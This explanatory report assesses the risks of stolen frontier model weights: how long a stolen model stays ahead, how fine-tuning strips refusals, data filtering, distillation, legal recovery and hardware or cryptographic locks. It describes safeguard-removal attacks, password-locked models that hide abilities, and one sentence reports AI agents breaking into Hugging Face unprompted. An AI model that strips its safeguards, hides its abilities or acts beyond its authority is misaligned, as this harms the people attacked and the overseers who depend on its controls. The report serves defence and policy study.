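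The gap can also widen quickly. On October 23, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leading model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to Willison. Six weeks later, after closed models had improved, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best of them, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported.

The later a model is stolen after its release, the less time the thief has before an open-weight model catches up. By Raschka's index, a thief who took Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out at the start of September would have been ahead for about nine weeks, until Moonshot published Kimi's weights. A thief who took it in mid-October would have been ahead for less than three weeks.

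This limits what the theft adds, but the copy remains as dangerous as it was on the first day. Because an index is an average, an open-weight model could match the stolen one overall and still be much worse at what the holder wants it for, such as breaking into computers. The delay is this short only because some companies choose to publish strong models. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped, a stolen model could stay ahead for much longer.

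The most serious objection is that Raschka's index counts only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Some certainly hold strong models back for a while, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra. Any such delay adds to a thief's lead. If a developer lost a model four months before its planned release, and open-weight models took three or four months after release to match it, the thief would be ahead for seven or eight months. A thief who can reach a company's stored weights has good reason to take the newest ones.

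Outsiders can't measure these private leads, so three to four months is a fair estimate for a model already on sale but could be far too short for an unreleased one. The developer can make a better estimate by testing its own copy against the best open-weight models on the abilities that worry responders most, and repeating the test whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out.

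## What a third party can make the model do

Once a stolen model runs on someone else's machines, the developer's filters, account checks, usage limits and logs no longer apply, because they remain on the developer's servers. A hosted service can also put hidden marks in the text, images or audio it generates so that others can recognize them as AI-made, but Tse and colleagues point out that whoever has the stolen model can run it without the marking software.

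The weights have some built-in protection. Some developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Someone who has the weights can undo refusal training because the model is still able to do what it refuses to do. Adding the missing knowledge takes more work, because they have to find it and teach it to the model.

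Nearly all the research on how long these protections last uses small open-weight models. The results are relevant to stolen models because a thief can alter the weights in the same ways, but the leading hosted models are probably hundreds of times larger.

### How long trained refusals last

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. It excluded attacks that lowered the model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

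Larger models were no more resistant. After training on only 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapted a stolen model to its own business could accidentally remove some of them.

Once one holder of the weights has trained a model to rarely refuse, anyone who receives the altered copy can use it without repeating the training. The copy may also have a hidden behavior that the holder added. Developers seldom report testing a model against harmful fine-tuning before they publish its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found published results from such pre-release tests for only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

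Researchers have tried to train models so that their refusals survive such attacks. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys 15 of these defenses and sorts them into two strategies. Some defenses try to stop the model from learning harmful answers, for instance by simulating a short attack during training and penalizing any progress it makes. Others let the model learn harmful answers but make that learning damage its general abilities, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies but is useless.

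Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defenses on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three settings, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale of 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the most aggressive setting, the defended models finished within 0.013 of an undefended one. One defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. In several runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is a partial success for the defender.

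These attacks were fairly unsophisticated, since the researchers varied little except the length of training. Varying that is enough to cause trouble for the defender, who has to choose a defense before the weights leave the developer's control, because whoever holds them can then train for as long as they like.

Hossain and colleagues also found that no defense withstood full-strength attacks. Among the better results, a defense called TAR lowered one model's worst score by 0.12, but that model got only about 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Another, Booster, cut an attacked model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the researchers limited the attack to 64 updates of the weights and made only 2% of the data harmful. A developer could impose limits like those on customers who fine-tune a hosted model, but not on someone who has stolen the model.

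Some attacks need no retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) used two such attacks, which draw out what a model has already learned. It concluded that current defenses leave harmful knowledge from early training in place. Including one of these attacks in the safety training reduced the success rate of both that attack and fine-tuning attacks.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

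A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all of these, while a milder one had a small AI classifier review some of them and put back those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

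O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training data. The filtering held up through 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training could withstand. This is the strongest published result for any protection that stays with the weights when they are copied.

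The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would probably cost $100 to $150 to rent for that long. At that pace, the few hundred updates that undo most other defenses would take an hour or less. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 10,000 updates can probably run many more.

Good training text may be harder to get than chips. One collection used for such training came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and it contains only stand-ins for dangerous material. Assembling truly dangerous text would take rarer expertise, which could stop a small group. A state with its own weapons scientists would have much less trouble, but it would also need the model's help less.

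Filtering fails when the holder supplies the missing knowledge along with the question. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage. How much this helps an attacker is debatable, because someone who can find the right document can also read it. A strong model might still explain the document, correct its mistakes and help apply it.

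O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but works much less well for general tendencies such as abusiveness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They also trained models on false information about biological threats and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Filters that remove individual tokens instead of whole documents might work better. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than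 1,500 times the size of the largest model they tested. A model that capable may also be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

Filtering has an added advantage for developers who host their models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these developers could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A thief who copied the weights would then lack the database unless they stole that too.

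### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking ability

In October, Moonshot applied the idea of removing dangerous material to a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the change when it introduced the model, amid fears that increasingly autonomous AI would make hacking worse, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Removing cyberattack material from the model's training cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

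Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This could still matter in a long attack. If an attacker needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row, with no retries, the chance of success would fall from about 37% to 12%. But real attackers can usually retry, and a model that succeeds four times out of five will soon get past most single failures.

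*Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to share K3's base model and to differ mainly in post-training, the later training that improves a base model at particular tasks. If so, the same base weights led to a score of 33% after one round of post-training and 90.5% after another. A well-funded holder of a stolen model might therefore restore the missing points, or train the model to do things its developer never got it to do. Developers should allow for this when they test their own copy to judge the danger.

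The small drop also fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between facts and general tendencies. Much of what a model needs to find a software flaw is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers.

### What a hostile holder would use it for

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, so the evidence about what someone would do with stolen weights comes from tests and from misuse of hosted or open-weight models.

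The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human asking them to. Someone with stolen weights could use the model for such attacks unobserved, and the developer would have no account to close.

People also use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. Bengio and colleagues describe these harms as well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A stolen model would probably add little to these harms, since writing a scam email does not require the best model. A state could also use a stolen model for surveillance, though this is an inference. The model could read intercepted messages on a closed network, so the state would not have to send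 them to a foreign company, but an open-weight model could do much of the same work.

The main evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes from testing. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, though this is weaker than finding that the models would help. Some of those safeguards are filters that run on the companies' servers, so a thief would have the model without them.

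A rival AI company could speed up its research by having a stolen model write code and run experiments, or by training its own models on the stolen model's answers. This is also an inference, although US agencies accuse several companies of already collecting answers from hosted models for training.

A holder could also study the copy to find weaknesses in the version that the developer still serves. With the weights, they can measure exactly how each change to a prompt affects the answer, and try millions of prompts without having an account banned. Tse and colleagues count this kind of access as a benefit of open-weight models because it lets safety researchers test more realistically than they can from outside, but it would help a thief in the same way. Some direct evidence for the risk comes from 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues showed that prompts designed to defeat open-weight models'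 refusals could also work on hosted models. A stolen copy should be more useful for finding such prompts than an unrelated model, at least until the developer changes the served version. The developer's separate filters would still be an obstacle, and the thief could not study them from the weights.

### Abilities that spread without the weights

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of training their models on answers taken from American ones. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies had collected billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used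 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide the customer's identity, and they allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and providers "to avoid single-point detection", according to a passage quoted by Defense One (2026). MiniMax reportedly began collecting answers from a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek allegedly got models to write out their reasoning step by step, although the developers restrict this. Such reasoning is valuable because a model trained on it can learn methods as well as answers.

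Distillation can be cheap. Even at $50 per million tokens, five times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro's output, a billion tokens would cost $50,000. The buyer still has to train a model on them, but doesn't have to break into anyone's servers.

The agencies gave unusual detail about which models each company targeted, but SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. They wrote that the government was probably aware of them. The advisory was also part of a wider White House effort against distillation, which gave the agencies a reason to present the problem as serious.

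It is less clear how much ability a model gains from another through distillation. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that companies that rely on distillation should have little confidence in the models they produce, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He was partly predicting that detection would improve, and he had an interest in discouraging distillation.

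Tests of Kimi K3 offer some support for the view that distilled models have gaps. It trailed leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could explain the result if the American models refused many hacking requests, leaving few good answers to copy. But Moonshot's next model did far better on the company's hacking test, so any such gap may not last long.

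A theft would make distillation much easier. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows, read all of the model's written reasoning, and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which hosted services show only in part or not at all. The agencies advise developers to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. That could harm legitimate customers who send many requests, and it has no effect on a stolen copy. If a holder has already trained another model on the copy's answers, deleting the stolen weights will not remove what that model has learned.

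### How much a stolen copy adds

The case for worrying less about a stolen model depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Open-weight models are only months behind, and a holder can remove their refusals just as easily. Kimi K3, which scored 33% on Moonshot's test, completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its successor scores 81%, and Moonshot published the weights on November 4 for anyone to download. Criminals can therefore already get a model with no account or filter without stealing one.

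The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has told US lawmakers that AI's current hacking abilities are part of a long trend rather than a sudden jump. If that is right, open-weight developers should reach the same level soon. But the group also called the risks credible and considered distillation a reason to take them more seriously.

The marginal-risk argument is convincing for fraud, and for stolen models that open-weight models have nearly matched. It is much weaker for a model that has a dangerous capability no open-weight model has. Kimi K3's poor results on software exploits suggest that such gaps occur.

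The argument also depends on a baseline that changes as more models are released. If each new model is judged only against what is already public, each increase in danger can look small while the total grows. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind, warned that their growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

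The timing of a theft matters most when the model is not yet on general sale, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April. A thief who took its weights that month could have used it, with no filter or log on its use, to search widely used software for the same flaws that Anthropic's partner companies were looking for, before those companies had time to fix them.

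## Getting a copy back through courts, takedown notices and negotiation

A developer that learns who has its weights can demand them back, but recovering the model requires deleting every outside copy and independently confirming the deletion. No developer is publicly known to have done this after its weights had spread.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

An investigator can check a drive that the holder hands over, but not a backup, a rented server or a friend's computer that the holder never mentions.

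Searching for known files finds only exact copies. Investigators usually identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, and changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. The search will therefore miss a copy if its holder has rounded the weights to fewer bits, fine-tuned them or merged them with another model. An order to delete "the model" should also cover these altered versions.

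The most useful evidence is a complete record of where the file went, from the holder's machines and any storage company involved. Without one, the developer largely depends on the holder's word. In December 2023, Google took the word of Linwei Ding, one of its engineers, after noticing that he had uploaded company files to a personal account. According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any such material, but did not mention more than 500 confidential files he had uploaded earlier to another account.

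The tools for getting a copy deleted differ in whom they can force to act:

| Tool | Whom it binds | How fast it works | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takedown notice** | Websites that host the files, but not people who have already downloaded them | A day to a few weeks | The files reappear elsewhere, or the uploader contests the notice |
| **Trade-secret suit** | The holder and anyone working with the holder, if a court can reach them | Days for an emergency order, often years for a full case | The holder ignores the order, or a copy turns up with someone else |
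| **Criminal prosecution** | The accused, and anyone whose property police may search | Days for a search once police have a suspect, years for a verdict | Seized devices contain signs of earlier transfers |
| **Payment** | Nobody, in practice | Days | The thief asks for more money, or a copy goes on sale |
| **Diplomacy** | A government, as far as it keeps its promises | Months or years | Often nothing shows, unless the state uses the model openly or passes it on |

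### Takedown notices: LLaMA, Claude Code and Miqu

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can ask a website to remove infringing material, and a site that responds promptly avoids liability for what its users posted. The code-sharing site GitHub usually gives a user about one business day to make changes before it disables a repository, or project folder, according to its *DMCA Takedown Policy*. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* explains that the company checks whether a notice meets the legal requirements but does not judge the claim. If the user sends a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court.

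Meta tried using a takedown notice after its LLaMA model leaked. On March 3, 2023, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the model was soon easy to download through several torrents, CyberScoop reported. Torrent users download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central host to send a notice to. Meta sent its notice to GitHub on March 20 (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories because Meta's agent had checked a sample of the copies and believed that most or all of them infringed.

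That number overstates the result. The original repository offered a script that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere, so GitHub had removed 403 copies of a convenient download tool, while the torrents kept running. *Legal issue(s)*, a post by osanseviero on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, announced that Meta had also asked the site to remove a page. In June, two US senators complained that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The following month Meta published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download, which left little reason to pursue the old copies.

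At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for the harness of Claude Code, its coding agent. The leak did not expose any model's weights, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic used copyright takedown requests to force the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code*.

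Most of the 8,100 disabled repositories were probably not copies of the leak. Jenkins (2026) explains in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that they included many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it, about 1% of the original total, and GitHub could restore the rest.

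On April 1 people could still find the leaked code in various forms, including on decentralized services, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026). Overnight, the developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding agent to rewrite Claude Code in another programming language. The rewrite gathered 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online a month later. No court has decided whether it infringes. Nobody can rewrite a model's weights line by line, but a thief could get a similar result through distillation.

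The French company Mistral did not demand the removal of a model that leaked in 2024. On January 28, a user called Miqu Dev posted the 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mensch suggested on the leaker's Hugging Face page that the leaker might credit Mistral. About a year later, that page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, still listed all three versions of the file, the largest 48.8 gigabytes.

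Even a prompt takedown would soon have missed altered copies. Other users had converted the compressed weights back to 16 bits several times, according to a comment in the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*. *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a page by the user wolfram, describes building a larger model from one such conversion by stacking overlapping blocks of its layers. A hash search for the original files would find none of these altered copies. The larger model had only 28 downloads in the month before its page was recorded, so people seem to have lost interest in it without any enforcement.

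Mistral never sent a takedown notice for Miqu, its leaked model, so the case doesn't show how well one would have worked. The model was old, and Mistral could gain goodwill by being relaxed about the leak. A developer that had lost a model with dangerous hacking abilities would have much stronger reasons to try a takedown.

### Whether anyone owns the copyright in weights

A DMCA takedown notice requires a copyright, and developers may not have one in their model weights. Sidley Austin's US chapter in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* reports that no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights by mid-2026.

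Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over the work. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

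Ordinary software provides a good counterargument. A computer program usually reaches its users as object code, ones and zeros that hardly anyone can read, and copying it is still infringement. Someone who steals weights copies them just as literally. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their reply is persuasive, but no court has ruled on it.

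*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests treating a model's weights as a compressed version of the training data, or of a work derived from it. If courts accepted this, copyright could protect the weights, but the developer might not benefit, because much of the training data belongs to other people, who could then have their own claims over the weights.

Legal protection for model weights may differ by country. The European Union has a separate database right, based on investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers whether that right could cover weights. British law recognizes an author for computer-generated works, which might help a developer there. The United States offers neither option, however much a developer spent on training.

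A doubtful copyright claim can still get files removed for a while, because websites usually act on a notice before anyone tests the claim. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the developer has to sue to keep the files down. For an American work, that generally means registering the copyright first, so the developer would have to defend its claim to human authorship. A developer should expect someone to contest its notice, since wolfram's page already includes the claim that machine-produced weights cannot be copyrighted. A site can also remove stolen weights under its own rules, which avoids the copyright question.

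### Suing over a trade secret

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights better than copyright law does, because it does not require an author. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that encrypts its weights and limits who can access them should usually meet both conditions.

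The developer can then ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids the holder from using or sharing the weights. The judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, how an order would affect each side, and the public interest. A judge can issue an emergency order within days. In extraordinary circumstances, the Act also lets a judge order officers to seize devices without warning the holder. A hearing must follow within seven days. Seizure is probably the best civil remedy for a recent theft, because a holder who is warned has time to make another copy.

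A lawsuit can also uncover further copies. Chambers notes that each side can demand logs and, where relevant, model weights from the other, and that courts punish parties who destroy evidence. This creates a small conflict, because the holder must preserve files that the developer wants deleted. A neutral expert could resolve this conflict by taking custody of the files and destroying them after the case.

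Orders to delete a whole model are possible but exceptional, according to Chambers, and courts have hardly tested them in copyright cases. The case for such an order is simpler when the model itself was stolen than when a company trained its own model on someone else's data.

A trade-secret suit is much less useful once the weights are public. Information that anyone can download may no longer count as secret, and someone who downloaded it in good faith may have done nothing unlawful. The developer could still win damages from the original thief, but damages would not remove any copies. Enforcing a US judgment abroad is also uncertain, because the United States has not joined any broad treaty under which countries enforce one another's judgments.

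### Prosecuting the thief: Linwei Ding

Police can search a home and seize equipment, which a company can't do by itself. The prosecution of Ding gives some idea of what that achieves, although the case involved stolen documents about Google's AI technology, and public accounts of it don't mention weights.

Ding took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and put them in a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The FBI searched his home and accounts in January 2024, according to the indictment. It arrested him that March.

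In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage counts on August 20, a ruling reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and did not think it proved deliberate collusion with the Chinese government.

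On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller puts the additional fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

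Investigators evidently obtained the copies in the accounts and on the devices they searched. Public reports do not establish whether other copies exist. Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating and modifying Google's technology. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with the investment firm MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from making significant investments in any of the five, but do not require anyone to delete files or allow inspections.

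The search came about 20 months after the copying began. By common measures, publicly available models now keep their lead over open-weight ones for only three or four months, so a model stolen at the start of that lead would have lost most of its advantage before the search. Prosecution may still deter other insiders, but a sentence of less than a year is a fairly weak deterrent against stealing something so valuable.

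### Paying the thief, or bargaining

A developer that can contact the thief but can't identify them may want to pay, but paying hackers to delete stolen data hasn't reliably led to its deletion. PowerSchool, an American education software company, paid hackers after a breach in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. In May 2025, extortionists approached school districts with data from the same breach. When police took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid.

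Weights could be an even worse purchase, because a thief can secretly sell them to several buyers and the developer would have no obvious way to notice. The developer could spread the payment over months, on condition that no copy appears in public. That would give the thief a reason to keep the files private until the last installment, but it would not stop the thief from using them.

Bargaining looks more promising with an insider whom the developer has already identified. A prosecutor could offer a lighter charge in exchange for every device, every password and a full account of who else received the files. The insider would then risk losing the deal by lying, and investigators could check the account against logs. A researcher who downloaded a leaked model out of curiosity may delete it when asked.

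### When a state has the copy

A foreign court order has little force against a state's intelligence agency. The developer's government can protest, impose sanctions or offer something in exchange for the copy, but it can't search that state's computers. In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement covered future conduct and included no way to check whether anyone had deleted files already taken. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of violating it.

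A model on a closed network is harder for inspectors to find than missile silos, which they can count from above, because it could be in any building with a few servers. A government negotiating over stolen weights would therefore do better to ask the other state not to publish them or pass them to others. Outsiders have some chance of noticing if the state breaks that promise, and both sides have an interest in keeping a dangerous model away from criminals. Such a deal would at best limit the model's spread, since the state would keep its copy.

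### When recovery is plausible

A developer has a realistic chance of recovering every copy of a stolen model if it knows who took the weights, a cooperative court has jurisdiction over that person, and nobody has shared the files yet. Suppose an engineer copies a model to a personal drive on Friday and the developer's monitoring detects it over the weekend. On Monday, a judge orders the seizure of the engineer's devices, and storage companies preserve their logs. If the logs cover the whole weekend and show no further transfer, investigators can be fairly confident that they have every copy, though the engineer might have copied the drive using a computer they don't know about.

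A delay of a few days could ruin the chance of getting the copy back, because the engineer might post the files online or fly to a country that won't cooperate. If the developer first learns of the theft when a torrent appears, takedown notices and lawsuits can make the weights harder to find, but the developer should plan for some copies to survive.

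## Locks that must be built in before the theft

A developer can't send a switch-off command to a stolen copy of its model on someone else's disk, so any lock that stops the copy from running must be built in before the theft. Most such locks depend on a secret, usually a cryptographic key, and fail if the thief gets the secret too.

### Encrypted weights and the path of the key

Encryption turns the weights into data that looks random to anyone without the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to guess. A state with only the encrypted file is therefore no better off than an amateur. Random-looking data also doesn't compress, so a thief would have to move the file at full size. The 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved would work only after decryption.

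The developer still has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing limits this to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's own operating system and administrators can't read. The key typically gets there as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and keeps that key in a separate key service.
2. An inference machine starts up. Its processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key built into the chip.
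3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. This check is called attestation.
4. If both are correct, the service sends the weights' key in a form that only the protected area of that machine can read.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection.
6. The accelerators do their arithmetic on the decrypted numbers.

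A thief who copies the disk after the first step has nothing usable, but one who copies the decrypted weights from memory has the whole model and can run it anywhere. A thief could also attack the key service. For example, an administrator who can add programs to the approved list could have the key sent to a program that writes the decrypted weights to disk.

The developer can change the key on its own copy after a theft, but the stolen file will still open with the old key. Destroying every copy of the old key, including backups, helps more because it makes the stolen file permanently useless if the thief never had that key. Of the methods available today, this comes closest to disabling a copy from a distance.

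Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important AI security priority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published support for it, and the large cloud companies and chipmakers already sell suitable hardware. Most of the work so far covers inference, but training machines also hold saved versions of a model, some of them nearly finished, and a thief will look for the least protected copy.

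Someone with physical access to the hardware may also get around it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas, including, in some cases, the keys used for attestation. An attacker with the attestation keys can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

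That matters most when the developer doesn't own the building where the model runs. Gekker and colleagues say one benefit of confidential computing is that hosted models can run on customers' own servers, but a customer's staff could open the server cases.

### A sealed device for the weights

To defend against the most capable attackers, Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and run all inference inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. A protected server today relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands. It would store the weights in memory that the developer can write to only once. Fixed pathways would carry the weights to the circuits that use them, and none would lead out of the device. If the device detected tampering,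 it would erase its secrets.

Banks already protect cryptographic keys with sealed devices called hardware security modules, but these contain relatively simple chips. A secure weight module would need something close to a full AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production, and they want it to slow inference by less than 10%. They cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years.

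The module would make a model more like an ordinary object, because a thief would have to take the device and the owner would notice it was missing. The thief might still be able to query the model on the stolen device unless the device also needed regular authorization from the developer.

Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because a useful model has to give answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could return less detailed outputs, add noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider leakage of a model's abilities through its outputs an open problem. The module also does not protect weights that the developer has not yet loaded into it, such as those still in training.

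### Models that need a password or a particular chip

Encryption and sealed devices do not help once a thief has the decrypted weights, so researchers have tried to build locks into the weights themselves.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They wanted to know whether safety tests could miss hidden abilities, but their results also apply to theft. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. Unlocking one skill could unlock others, including some with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could score the model's answers, training it to get higher scores often still worked.

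A password lock therefore has the same weakness as trained refusals, and tamper-resistant training has not cured it.

Another approach puts the secret in a chip. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), by Chakraborty and colleagues, describes image classifiers trained to depend on a secret key. An authorized chip uses the key to select which values inside the network to multiply by minus one. Without the key, accuracy dropped by 73 to 80%. The paper also reports that the lock withstood fine-tuning, but the models tested were tiny compared with a modern language model.

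Such a key may also be easier to find than an encryption key. A nearly correct encryption key gives only noise, so a thief can't tell that it is close. But a network with a few wrong signs might work slightly better than one with many, which would let the thief correct the key a piece at a time. A thief who obtained an authorized chip would not need to find the key.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford and colleagues made some models work badly if someone rounded their weights to fewer bits. They tied others to characteristics of particular hardware, such as the number of cycles an arithmetic operation takes. They found that the locks added little work or delay for authorized users. They aimed to make unauthorized use inconvenient, which might deter a small business. A state's engineers could probably imitate the right hardware in software or retrain the model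 for different chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware-specific models its lowest grade for technological readiness, the grade for methods that lack even working prototypes. That seems a little harsh given Clifford and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has publicly demonstrated such a lock on a leading language model. A developer that used one would also have to keep buying compatible chips.

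### Code that reports home or expires

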